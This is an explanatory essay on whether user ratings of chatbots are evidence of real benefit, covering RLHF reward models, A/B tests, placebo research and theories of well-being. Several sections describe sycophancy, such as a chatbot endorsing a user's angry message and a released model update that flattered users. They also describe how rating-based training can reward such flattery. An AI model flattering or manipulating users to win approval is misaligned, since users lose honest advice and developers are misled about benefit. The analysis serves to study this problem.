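# Whether user satisfaction ratings show that an AI system benefits its users

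## What users rate and how ratings train a model

Companies that run AI chat systems routinely collect satisfaction ratings, which are users' reports of how good a response or a conversation was. A rating may be a thumbs-up, a score or a choice between two answers. The companies use ratings to check how well a system is doing and to train later versions to give more of the answers people rate highly. This practice relies on the assumption that people like an answer because it benefited them. Benefit means an improvement in what the person needed, such as a correct belief, a finished task, a learned skill, better health or better well-being.

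Suppose a woman who has quarrelled with her sister writes an angry message late in the evening and asks a chatbot whether to send it. The chatbot answers that her anger makes sense, that the message is honest and that she has a right to be heard. She feels better and presses thumbs-up. Her rating shows that she liked the answer, but she gave it before she could know whether sending the message would do her any good.

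The user's positive rating is good evidence that she liked the answer and rather poor evidence of anything else. She gave it before sending the message to her sister, so it cannot reflect what her sister did after reading it. The rating would look the same whether she would have liked any warm reply or was right to like this one because her sister needed to hear what the message said.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In a very small share of them, users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of such regret received fewer thumbs-up than average. Those that carried only a risk of it, because the user was handing a personal decision to Claude, received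 more than average. So the ratings seem to have reflected the harm mainly where the user had already noticed it, though nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

### Kinds of rating and kinds of rater

Thumbs and emoji reactions are the easiest ratings to collect, but most users never give them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's AI assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation. A company that counts hearts is therefore measuring an unrepresentative sample of what its system does.

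Scoring an answer takes more thought. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a scale from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to 5 for a correct, clear and notably helpful one. In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Some interfaces also let the rater mark how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer the rater preferred. A survey can cover a whole conversation or a month of use. The woman in the example could fill one out a week later, when she knows how her sister reacted.

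Companies also infer satisfaction from behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta develops its AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and treats a user's reply within ten minutes as a sign of satisfactory content. That seems to overcount satisfaction, since people also reply quickly to correct a mistake. Return visits are another behavioural sign, but they take longer to observe. Han and colleagues defined a retained user as one still active 8 to 14 days after first use. They found that a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on that first day, but the result is still a correlation, and people who like a product will both press hearts and come back.

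It matters a good deal who does the rating. Unlike the woman with the angry message, a paid rater judges answers to other people's questions. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and asked them to judge responses to prompts written mostly by its customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a contractor could misunderstand what a prompt's writer intended.

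A contractor reading about the quarrel isn't angry, so she has less reason than the user to enjoy an answer that says the user is right. Lambert mentions that the researcher John Schulman asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the danger of rewarding agreement. But the contractor doesn't know the sister and will never find out whether the message helped.

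Meta's own researchers disagree about whether to rely on everyday users or trained raters. Han and colleagues argue that trained raters working from guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. Nie and colleagues found the behaviour of live users noisy even after heavy filtering and kept trained raters as their main source. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out that companies are still drawn to user ratings because they cost nothing, fit the commercial interest in satisfied customers and allow a system to adapt to each person. They also give reasons to distrust these ratings: users like to have their views confirmed, rate before slow harms appear and cannot see everything the system did.

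### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI described in unusual detail how it used RLHF to train InstructGPT, and though that system is now old, the basic steps are still used.

OpenAI began with a language model that had learned to predict text, and trained it further on example answers that contractors had written. The resulting starting model could follow instructions. It then produced several answers to each prompt, and contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. These records of which answer a person preferred make up the preference data.

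Human raters are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so OpenAI fitted a second model to stand in for them. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual way to fit it relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which ties the numbers to the choices people make:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Suppose the reply that endorses the angry message scores 2.0 and a reply that suggests waiting until morning scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that a rater would choose the endorsement about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.50, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95.

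Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the endorsement and 1.31 if she chose the advice to wait. In the second case, the procedure moves the two scores closer together.

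Two features of the formula limit what a score can show about benefit. First, only the difference between scores counts, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and there is no zero point above which an answer begins to help. As Lambert notes, the reward model can still learn from raters' choices when all the answers they compare may be wrong. Second, the difference depends on how reliably people prefer one answer, regardless of the stakes. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a friendlier greeting, the difference in scores will be large. If a piece of advice would save a quarter of readers from a serious mistake but mildly annoy the rest, an answer that includes it will probably score lower than one that doesn't.

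The reward model also predicts raters' choices only moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models picked the preferred answer about 72% of the time for raters whose choices were used in training, and about 70% of the time for other raters. The raters agreed with one another at about the same rate.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more answers like those that scored well. No person looks at these answers. If answers endorsing angry messages tend to score higher than advice to wait, the language model will endorse such messages more often, including for people who would have done better to wait.

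Developers do not let this run freely. A reward model has seen human judgements only on answers of roughly the sort the starting model gives, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in its data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT. For a single answer the quantity to maximise is

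score − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets how strict the penalty is. Take β as 0.1 for illustration. If training has made an answer 20 times more probable than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3.0, the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 2.0 counts as 1.7. The aim is to limit over-optimisation, which means pushing a measure so hard that it keeps rising while the thing it stood for stalls or falls. The penalty measures only how far the model has moved, though. A shift toward flattery costs as much as an equally large shift toward candour, and flattery that the starting model already had costs nothing.

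A thumbs-up needs slightly different handling because it rates a single answer, with no rejected alternative to compare it with. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. They combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on data from paid raters. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the three versions they compared. Nie and colleagues gave user behaviour a smaller role. They used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted replies to help select good answers as training examples, but based the reinforcement learning on scores fitted to trained raters' preferences.

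### Ratings and the choice of what to release

Companies also use ratings to decide whether to release a model. Before replacing a model, a company usually runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the current one and compares what they do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures the company examines in these tests. Favourable results from such a test contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it began withdrawing three days later.

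Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic and measured for a week. Their "breadth" metric is the average share of periods in which a user engaged, and "depth" is the amount of engagement among those who engaged. Seven of the eight models they deployed after the public launch improved on both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Random assignment makes the breadth figures strong evidence that the new models caused more use. The depth figures are slightly weaker evidence because a new model can change who engages, which makes the engaged users in the two groups less comparable. Neither metric measures whether the extra conversation benefited people, and the researchers don't claim that either does, since their stated goal is engagement.

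A reward model can also screen candidate versions before users try them. Across ten past versions of Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues found that their model's predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts later measured in live tests. They recommend such screening only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the heart model mostly captures a positive tone.

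### Training signals other than ratings

Ratings are only one influence on how a chatbot behaves in 2026. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers reward the model for being right, whether or not anyone likes the result. They also use other AI models to grade answers against written principles (often called a constitution) or a list of criteria for the particular request. OpenAI says its signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published specification of model behaviour, and whether users like the answers, but it doesn't say how much weight each one gets. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role.

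These signals cover some requests better than others. No program can check whether the woman should send her message, so training for such questions relies on principles, graders and ratings. An AI grader that reads only the conversation, like a paid rater, has no information about what happened next.

### What could count as benefit

Her case also shows that there are several kinds of benefit. The simplest is accuracy, which here means whether the chatbot correctly told her how the message was likely to be received. Task success depends on her goal. She has a well-written message, if that was all she wanted, but it is too early to tell whether it will mend the quarrel. Learning would mean that she handles the next quarrel better without asking the chatbot. Health is hardly at stake here, though it would be the main concern if she had asked about skipping a medicine. Well-being is how she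 fares over the following weeks. Approval on later reflection is whether she would still want the same advice once she knew how things turned out.

These can conflict. For example, a student who has a chatbot write an essay finishes the task but may learn nothing. Users' later approval is an imperfect way to settle such conflicts. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs with a chatbot's encouragement kept believing them and expressed no regret.

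The chatbot's reply may have been sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. She also might have calmed down by midnight whatever it said. Medical researchers have long had to deal with the second problem. A placebo response is any improvement that patients report or doctors measure after an inactive treatment, whatever its cause, so it includes recoveries that would have happened anyway. The placebo effect is the part of that response caused by receiving the treatment and expecting it to work.

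To tell them apart, researchers need a control group, which gets a comparison treatment or none and shows what would have happened anyway. Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Blinding keeps participants or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. It matters most when the outcome is the patient's own report. In one trial, asthma patients reported relief from an inert inhaler, although it improved their measured breathing no more than no treatment did.

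An A/B test of two chatbots has a control group and randomisation, and it can be partly blinded if users don't know which version they are talking to. But no test can hide the warmth of a reply from users, and their ratings may mostly reflect that warmth.

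## When a rating is evidence of benefit

A high rating is evidence that a user benefited only if users who benefit are more likely to give one than users who don't. The larger the difference between those two rates, the stronger the evidence. A company can't work out that difference from its overall thumbs-up rate alone.

The usual measure of this gap is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(thumbs-up if the user benefited) / P(thumbs-up if the user did not)

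A ratio above 1 means that a thumbs-up is evidence of benefit, a ratio of 1 means that it isn't evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means that it is evidence against benefit. Philosophers call this rule the law of likelihood, which *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) credits to Ian Hacking. Calculating the probability of benefit also requires a prior, which is how likely benefit seemed before the rating. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds.

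In the three invented cases below, half of the users benefit, so the prior odds are 1 to 1.

| Request | Thumbs-up if the user benefited | Thumbs-up if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of benefit after a thumbs-up | Chance of benefit after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet formula, which the user tries before rating | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% |
| Advice on a quarrel, which the user rates at once | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 40% |
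| An opinion on a weak business plan, where the useful answer is unwelcome | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 42% | 63% |

For the formula, a thumbs-up raises the odds of benefit from even to 8 to 1, or 8 chances in 9. For the quarrel, a thumbs-up barely changes the estimate and a thumbs-down changes it somewhat more, so complaints are more informative where nearly everyone approves. For the business plan, a thumbs-up makes benefit less likely. The last column assumes that every user rates, but in practice few do.

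The chance that a user benefited also depends on the prior. If only one user in ten benefited from the formulas, a thumbs-up with the same ratio of 8 would raise that chance from 10% to 47%.

Collecting more ratings doesn't strengthen a weak ratio. In the quarrel case, the overall thumbs-up rate is 75%. Suppose the company makes the replies slightly warmer, which benefits nobody but raises the thumbs-up rate by five points both among users who benefited and among those who didn't. The overall rate rises to 80%, the same rate the old tone would have produced if every user had benefited. More ratings would measure the 80% more precisely, but the company could still mistake the effect of the warmer tone for a benefit to users.

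### The parts of a reported improvement

These calculations require knowing who benefited. Often the only evidence is a user's report of feeling better, which can have five explanations. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might feel better by the next day because anger fades (natural recovery). She might have turned to the chatbot when she felt unusually bad, so that she was likely to feel closer to normal later anyway (regression to the mean). Expecting the conversation to calm her might have calmed her. She might feel much the same but say she feels better to please whoever is asking. Or the reply itself might have helped by changing how she saw the quarrel.

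Regression to the mean is the hardest of these to see. Suppose people score their distress from 0 to 10, the average is 4 and the spread is the same every week, and scores taken a week apart correlate at 0.5. The expected later score is then

average + correlation × (first score − average)

For people who open a chatbot on a day when they score 8, this gives 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 6. Their scores would have fallen by 2 points on average without the chatbot. If they use it and report 5 a week later, the fall is 3 points, and the chatbot accounts for at most 1 of those points.

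The fall in this example appears because people were picked, or picked themselves, on a bad day. It would appear even if nobody recovered and their distress went up and down around the same level for years. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives the same calculation for height. When parents are two inches above average, the best prediction is that their children will be only 1.4 inches above it, even though the children's heights vary more. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers follow up only people they selected based on their first score. Both conditions hold when people come to a chatbot upset and it asks about their mood.

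Sellers of health software already profit when people mistake improvement that would have happened anyway for a benefit of the product. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes a vendor that enrols people who had a heart attack the year before and compares their medical costs with those from the year of the heart attack. The costs fall, but they would have fallen without the software too. *Not just spontaneous remission* points out that psychotherapy patients also often improve between screening and the start of treatment, before any therapy could have affected them.

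Medical trials give some idea of how much of patients' improvement comes from the treatment itself. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials, with 2,900 patients in total, that randomly assigned patients to no treatment, a placebo or an active treatment. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations, placebo patients by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. So about 24% of the improvement in treated patients would have happened anyway, another 20% came from the placebo effect, and 56% came from the treatment. The treatment's share may be lower than that, since the researchers suspected that poor blinding had inflated some of the results.

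The shares varied widely by condition. For phobia, the improvement under placebo was 74% of the improvement under treatment, while untreated insomnia patients did not improve. The method of subtracting one group's result from another's also applies to chatbots, though the averages do not. The parts of the improvement that the subtraction removes depend on which groups are compared.

| Comparison | Parts it removes | Parts that remain |
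|---|---|---|
| The same users before and after | None | All five |
| Users who get no chatbot, or who wait for one | Natural recovery and regression to the mean | Expectation, the wish to please and the effect of the chatbot itself |
| Users who get a convincing sham | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, expectation and the wish to please | The effect of the chatbot itself |
| Users who get another real source of help and expect as much from it | Whatever the two sources have in common | The difference between the two sources |

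Each of these comparisons has a weakness. People in a no-treatment group know they got nothing, and Krogsbøll and colleagues note that they may feel deprived and describe their state more negatively, which makes the other group's treatment look better. A sham removes the effect of expectation only if people can't tell it from the real thing, and it is hard to say what would count as an inert conversation, because almost any fluent reply has some effect. The last comparison is the practical one, and companies make it when they run A/B tests. These tests can show that users prefer one version to another, but not that either is better than using neither.

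Whether to subtract the effect of expectation depends on whether one is measuring how users feel or what the model's advice contributed. If the woman grew calm because she expected to, she is still calm. But a walk or a call to a friend might have calmed her in the same way, and a company that credits its model's advice is wrong about the cause.

### What makes a rating informative

A rating has a high likelihood ratio when people rarely approve of answers that did them no good. It helps most if the rater can observe the outcome, as the spreadsheet user can by checking whether the total is right. People can't see their own blood pressure, and in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) found that survey answers substantially understated hypertension and lung disease compared with diagnostic tests on the same people. They also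 cite evidence that people's ratings of their overall health reliably predict mortality, so a person can apparently judge her general health fairly well even if she is a poor judge of one disease.

The outcome must also have happened before the user rates the response. The woman gave her thumbs-up before her sister had reacted to the message. Even a week later, she would know how her sister took it but could only guess how a gentler message would have gone.

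A rater who sees the outcome may still be unable to tell whether it is good. Amartya Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasts the patient's "internal" view of health with the "external" view of doctors. He compares self-reported illness in the United States and two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar. Going by those reports, the United States would be the least healthy of the three and Bihar, with its poor medical provision, the healthiest. Sen wants such figures read alongside people's education and access to care, because people who have seldom seen a doctor may not recognise an illness as one. The same could easily happen with chatbots. One that serves experts may get lower ratings than a worse one that serves beginners, because the experts notice the mistakes.

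Finally, users should have similar expectations of the options they compare. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers led participants to believe that a computer mouse had AI support. Participants expected to perform better with it, but their usability ratings, reported workload and measured performance were no different. So higher expectations do not always inflate ratings. The paper suggests that familiarity with the mouse may explain this. Mouse users can also see at once whether the pointer reached the target. Advice about a quarrel is much harder to check against expectations, so a company's announcement that a new model is its most capable yet may do more to inflate the model's ratings.

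### When the feeling is the benefit

Satisfaction ratings are the best evidence of benefit when the benefit is itself a feeling. If a user asks for a joke and laughs, the benefit has already occurred. The same is largely true for someone who wants distraction from pain or comfort after a bad day. Loneliness is a feeling about one's company, so a person who stops feeling lonely is no longer lonely, even if he is still alone. In these cases, liking the answer and benefiting from it nearly coincide, so the likelihood ratio is high. Even Sen, who has doubts about self-reports, grants that the internal view has a privileged position on sensory matters.

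Even when the benefit is comfort, ratings are limited evidence. A polite user may report more comfort than she feels, and the comfort may not last. Some unpleasant feelings also prompt people to get help they need. A chatbot that makes chest pain less frightening gives real comfort, but it may also keep someone from calling a doctor.

Users also know their own aims better than outsiders do. A man who asks for a short email probably wants a short email, and a researcher who scored the exchange by how much his writing improved would record a failure where he would see none. The woman who quarrelled with her sister may have decided after twenty years that she wants no more to do with her, and then a message that ends the relationship is a success. Any outside measure of benefit has to start from the right aim, and usually only the user can say what that is.

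### Accounts of well-being

How far these arguments apply depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Well-Being* sorts the answers into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Of the accounts of well-being, this one gives satisfaction ratings the most support, since it counts a pleasant conversation as good for the user because it is pleasant. But the balance covers a whole life, and relief one evening may lead to months of estrangement. Critics of hedonism also cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her ever learning that it was unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write the novel and not just feel that they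 have. A chatbot that calls a dull manuscript brilliant gives its writer some of the same false sense of achievement. According to the encyclopedia, the example is not a quick refutation, because a hedonist can reply that people who care about real achievements tend to get more pleasure in the end.

On desire theories, people are well off when they get what they want. Economists adopted this view partly because choices, unlike pleasures, are easy to observe. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a similar reliance on preferences dominates the theory and practice of AI alignment. On these theories, a desire is fulfilled when the person gets what she wanted, whatever she feels. A user who wrongly believes that his formula works may therefore give a high satisfaction rating even though he didn't get the working formula he wanted.

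Desire theorists also have to decide which desires count, and the standard problem cases have close counterparts among chatbot users:

- A furious teenager, forbidden to go to a nightclub, wants to shoot himself to spite his mother. Getting what he wants at that moment plainly isn't best for him, and the woman's wish to send her message could be a milder case of the same thing.
- Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Taking it adds a fulfilled desire each day without improving the person's life. If a chatbot creates the wish to come back to it, its return visits may be fulfilled desires of this sort.
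- An orphan raised in a monastery chooses to stay because he has no idea what life outside would be like. Likewise, a user who has only ever met agreeable chatbots can't say whether she would prefer a candid one.

Some philosophers judge what benefits a person only by the desires she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. A thumbs-up from a user who doesn't know the outcome is weak evidence about those desires.

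On an objective-list theory, things such as knowledge and friendship are good even for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Ratings are then evidence of benefit only to the extent that people like what is on the list. Critics commonly complain that such lists are elitist. One reply is a hybrid view, on which knowledge or friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. Ratings have a more definite role on this view, because lasting dislike would count against benefit, though approval alone would not establish it.

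Many social scientists prefer to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction theories* argues that the view that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction is really a desire theory about one's life as a whole. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so it is very different from a judgment about one's whole life, even though both sound like measures of satisfaction.

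The choice of theory probably matters less than this suggests. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the disagreement about well-being as relatively narrow. If the message estranges the woman from a sister she loves, she is very likely worse off under each of these theories.

### Adaptive preferences

People also adjust what they want to what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1983), Elster calls such preferences adaptive and asks why justice should depend on satisfying wants that a lack of options has shaped. If only wants counted, keeping the fox from the grapes would do him no harm. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum applies the point to women who have not wanted things that tradition denied them, and concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for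 social policy.

A man who has given up on having friends might rate a companion chatbot very highly. His rating may accurately reflect how he feels and still be weak evidence of whether he would be better off with company. Someone who has never been able to afford a lawyer may be delighted with legal advice that a lawyer would call poor.

A high rating may still be evidence of benefit when the user's preferences have adapted to limited options. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many such preferences are fully rational. A housebound woman who comes to enjoy talking to a chatbot because visitors are rare may be making good use of what she has. Khader warns in *Adaptive preferences* that treating these preferences as failures of autonomy invites others to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. A sensible evaluator would therefore find out what alternatives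 the person has. If a man's rating would drop once he joined a choir, we learn something about the chatbot, but if there is no choir, the chatbot may still be the best option he has.

### The worry about paternalism

Anyone who discounts ratings on these grounds can seem to be telling users that they don't know what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2005) defines paternalism as interfering with a person against their will on the ground that it will make them better off or protect them from harm. John Stuart Mill rejected it for members of a civilised community, writing that a man's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him (reproduced in Pomona College's *Paternalism*, 2012).

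A researcher can measure benefit without taking any choice away from users, for example by checking whether the formula works or asking the woman a week later how things went. As the encyclopedia's entry on well-being points out, someone can also hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all interference in their lives. The worry about interference becomes serious when a company acts on its measurements and trains a chatbot to give people something other than what they asked for. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the awkward questions of who decides what belongs on the list of good things and whether it is permissible to set aside a person's preferences as misguided.

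If the chatbot advises the woman to wait until morning, it hasn't interfered with her, because she can still send the message. Refusing to help her write it comes closer to interference. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interfering with someone's decision-making. Under that definition, a chatbot that steered her toward patience by hiding the reasons for speaking up would be paternalistic, even if it drafted everything she asked for.

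*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes two liberal arguments against such interference. One is that permitting it does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. The paper also describes "soft" paternalism, which holds that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. A choice made in late-night anger might meet that condition, but a company could say the same about nearly any strong feeling, and it would be judging its own customers.

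Relying on ratings doesn't avoid paternalism. If most users reward reassurance and the company trains its chatbot accordingly, a user who wanted candour also gets reassurance, without being asked which she prefers. Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism in public policy by aiming at what people are able to do and leaving them to choose whether to do it. If a user asked for an angry message to her sister, a chatbot built on this principle would draft it and mention how the sister might take it.

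## Medical treatments that felt better than they worked

Doctors had to check whether treatments that felt helpful actually worked long before software companies faced a similar problem. A patient's report that a treatment helped her is much like a user's thumbs-up, but doctors can often measure her lung function or her walking as well. In some famous cases, the measurements contradicted what patients felt. In others, patients' own reports were enough to show whether a treatment worked, provided the patients didn't know whether they had received it.

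### Mesmerism and the metal tractors

Franz Anton Mesmer, a physician who moved to Paris in 1778, taught that all illness came from a disturbed flow of an invisible fluid through the body. He claimed to correct the flow with a method he called animal magnetism. Patients sat together around a tub while a practitioner stared at them, pressed on their abdomens and moved a finger or an iron rod near them. Some felt nothing, others felt heat or pain, and some fell into convulsions. Many patients said the treatment had relieved or cured them.

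In 1784 the French government appointed a nine-member royal commission, including Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, to investigate Mesmer's theory of animal magnetism. Mesmer refused to let anyone examine his methods, so the commissioners worked with Deslon, a doctor and former associate of his. They decided at the start not to count cures because many sick people recover without treatment, so a count could credit an imaginary fluid with natural recoveries (translated by Donaldson, 2014, in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism*). They thought that only an enormous number of cures, perhaps over several centuries, could settle the matter.

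The commissioners looked instead for immediate effects. They sat at a private tub once a week for up to two and a half hours and noticed nothing they could attribute to magnetism. Deslon also magnetised seven poor patients at Franklin's house, and three felt something. The commissioners remarked that these patients were being paid and might think that showing some effect would please those present.

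The next step was to separate the procedure from the patient's belief in it. An article in the James Lind Library traces this idea to a plan in Lavoisier's papers to test magnetism and imagination, each without the other. The resulting experiments are the first known blind comparisons of two treatments.

In one test, Deslon magnetised an apricot tree in Franklin's garden. The commissioners then led a blindfolded boy of about twelve, whom Deslon had picked for his sensitivity, to four other trees. The boy sweated and coughed at the first and felt worse at each later one, although he was getting further from the apricot tree. At the fourth, 48 feet from the apricot tree, he lost consciousness. Deslon objected that all trees are naturally magnetised. The commissioners replied that a sensitive person would then be unable to walk through a garden.

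The most informative experiments involved a linen worker, whom the report calls Mlle de B, because the commissioners saw her under three conditions.

| What the practitioner did | What she believed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deslon was magnetising her through a closed door | A full crisis within three minutes |
| Magnetised her for 30 minutes through a paper screen | She had come about some linen work | She chatted cheerfully and said that she was well |
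| Magnetised her openly, but with the "poles" arranged so that, in theory, nothing should happen | He was magnetising her properly | A full crisis within twelve minutes |

Her convulsions depended on what she believed and were unrelated to what the practitioner did. The commissioners accepted that patients' sensations were real and concluded that imagination, touch and the imitation of other patients had caused them.

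In these experiments, the commissioners tested only a few people, several of them chosen for their sensitivity. The experimenters knew the true conditions and deliberately asked leading questions. They also studied crises over minutes, so they could not tell whether patients who believed in the treatment recovered better over months. Deslon used this gap to argue that doctors should employ imagination to relieve the sick, while conceding that it played the largest part in the effects. The commissioners agreed that hope helps patients, but they thought daily convulsions were dangerous and might become a habit.

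John Haygarth, a physician in Bath, used the same approach fifteen years later to test "tractors", small metal rods that a practitioner drew over the skin to relieve pain. The American Elisha Perkins had patented them in 1796. Haygarth's *Of the Imagination, as a Cause and as a Cure of Disorders* describes how he made a wooden pair and painted them to look like metal. On 7 January 1799 he and a colleague tried them on five hospital patients with chronic rheumatism. Four said that their pain was relieved. The fifth, who felt no benefit, had a stiff ankle but no pain to relieve. Of the four, one could walk much better and was pleased to demonstrate it, and another felt easier for nine hours. The next day the metal tractors had about the same effect.

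Richard Smith, a surgeon in Bristol, repeated the test with lead, mahogany, pieces of bone, tobacco pipes and iron nails disguised with sealing wax. One patient, Robert Thomas, could not lift his hand from his knee. After about a week of daily sessions he could touch the mantelpiece, and he later carried coal for the nurse. Another patient found the touch of two pieces of mahogany so painful that he begged Smith to stop. Smith deliberately made a show of the treatment, with a stopwatch, a note-taker and talk of electricity. Haygarth advised anyone repeating the experiment to tell patients about the wonderful cures first, because the trial would be less successful otherwise.

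Haygarth found no detectable difference between the effects of wood and metal. He had no untreated group, so he could not determine how much of the relief came from expectation. A company that compares two chatbots has the same limitation. Natural recovery is unlikely to explain relief within minutes in patients who had been ill for months, but it is a more plausible explanation for Thomas, who improved over days.

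### Felt relief and measured breathing in asthma

*Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) included a comparison with no intervention. The researchers screened 79 people and randomised 46 with mild-to-moderate asthma, of whom 39 completed the study. At screening, albuterol, a drug that opens the airways, had improved breathing by at least 12% in all 46.

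The study had a crossover design, so every patient received every treatment and the researchers compared each patient's results across treatments. Each patient made twelve visits, in three blocks of four. In each block, patients received, in random order, an albuterol inhaler, an inhaler that seemed identical but contained no drug, sham acupuncture with a needle that did not pierce the skin, and no treatment. Staff measured how much air patients could force out in one second (FEV1) before the treatment and then every 20 minutes for two hours. Patients also scored their improvement from 0 to 10, and the researchers multiplied the score by ten to get a percentage.

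| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in FEV1 | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| How often FEV1 rose by 12% or more | 77% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Improvement that patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Patients who believed that the treatment was genuine | 73% | 66% | 85% | Not applicable |

At the no-treatment visits, FEV1 rose by 7.1% and patients reported 21% improvement. These changes include natural variation, regression to the mean, attention from staff and the effect of blowing into the machine repeatedly. The effect of apparently being treated is the difference between the placebo inhaler and no treatment, which was 0.4 percentage points for FEV1 and 24 points for reported improvement. The effect of the drug is the difference between albuterol and the placebo inhaler, which was 12.6 points for FEV1 but only 5 for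 reported improvement, and the 5-point difference could easily have arisen by chance.

Someone who saw only the patients' ratings would have concluded that a placebo inhaler works about as well as albuterol. The no-treatment visits showed that nearly all of the 7.5% rise in FEV1, a measure of lung function, after the placebo inhaler would have happened anyway. Without those visits, the rise would have looked like an effect of the inhaler.

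Wechsler and colleagues considered whether patients had reported relief from the placebos to please the staff. They thought this unlikely, because patients also reported some improvement after no treatment, when they had no reason to expect any. That argument isn't very strong, because a polite patient could give a low score after two hours without treatment and a higher one after somebody had gone to the trouble of treating her.

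The researchers also used a rating scale that no one had validated for asthma and that couldn't record worsening symptoms, and they didn't ask how bad the symptoms were before each treatment. Rolla, Bucca and colleagues (2011), in *Placebo and Other Interventions in Asthma*, objected that patients with mild asthma who sat resting in a hospital for two hours probably had no symptoms for albuterol to relieve. If so, the study doesn't show that patients can't feel the effect of a drug that works. But the placebo result would then be more surprising, because patients with little or nothing to relieve still reported about twice as much improvement after an empty inhaler as after no treatment.

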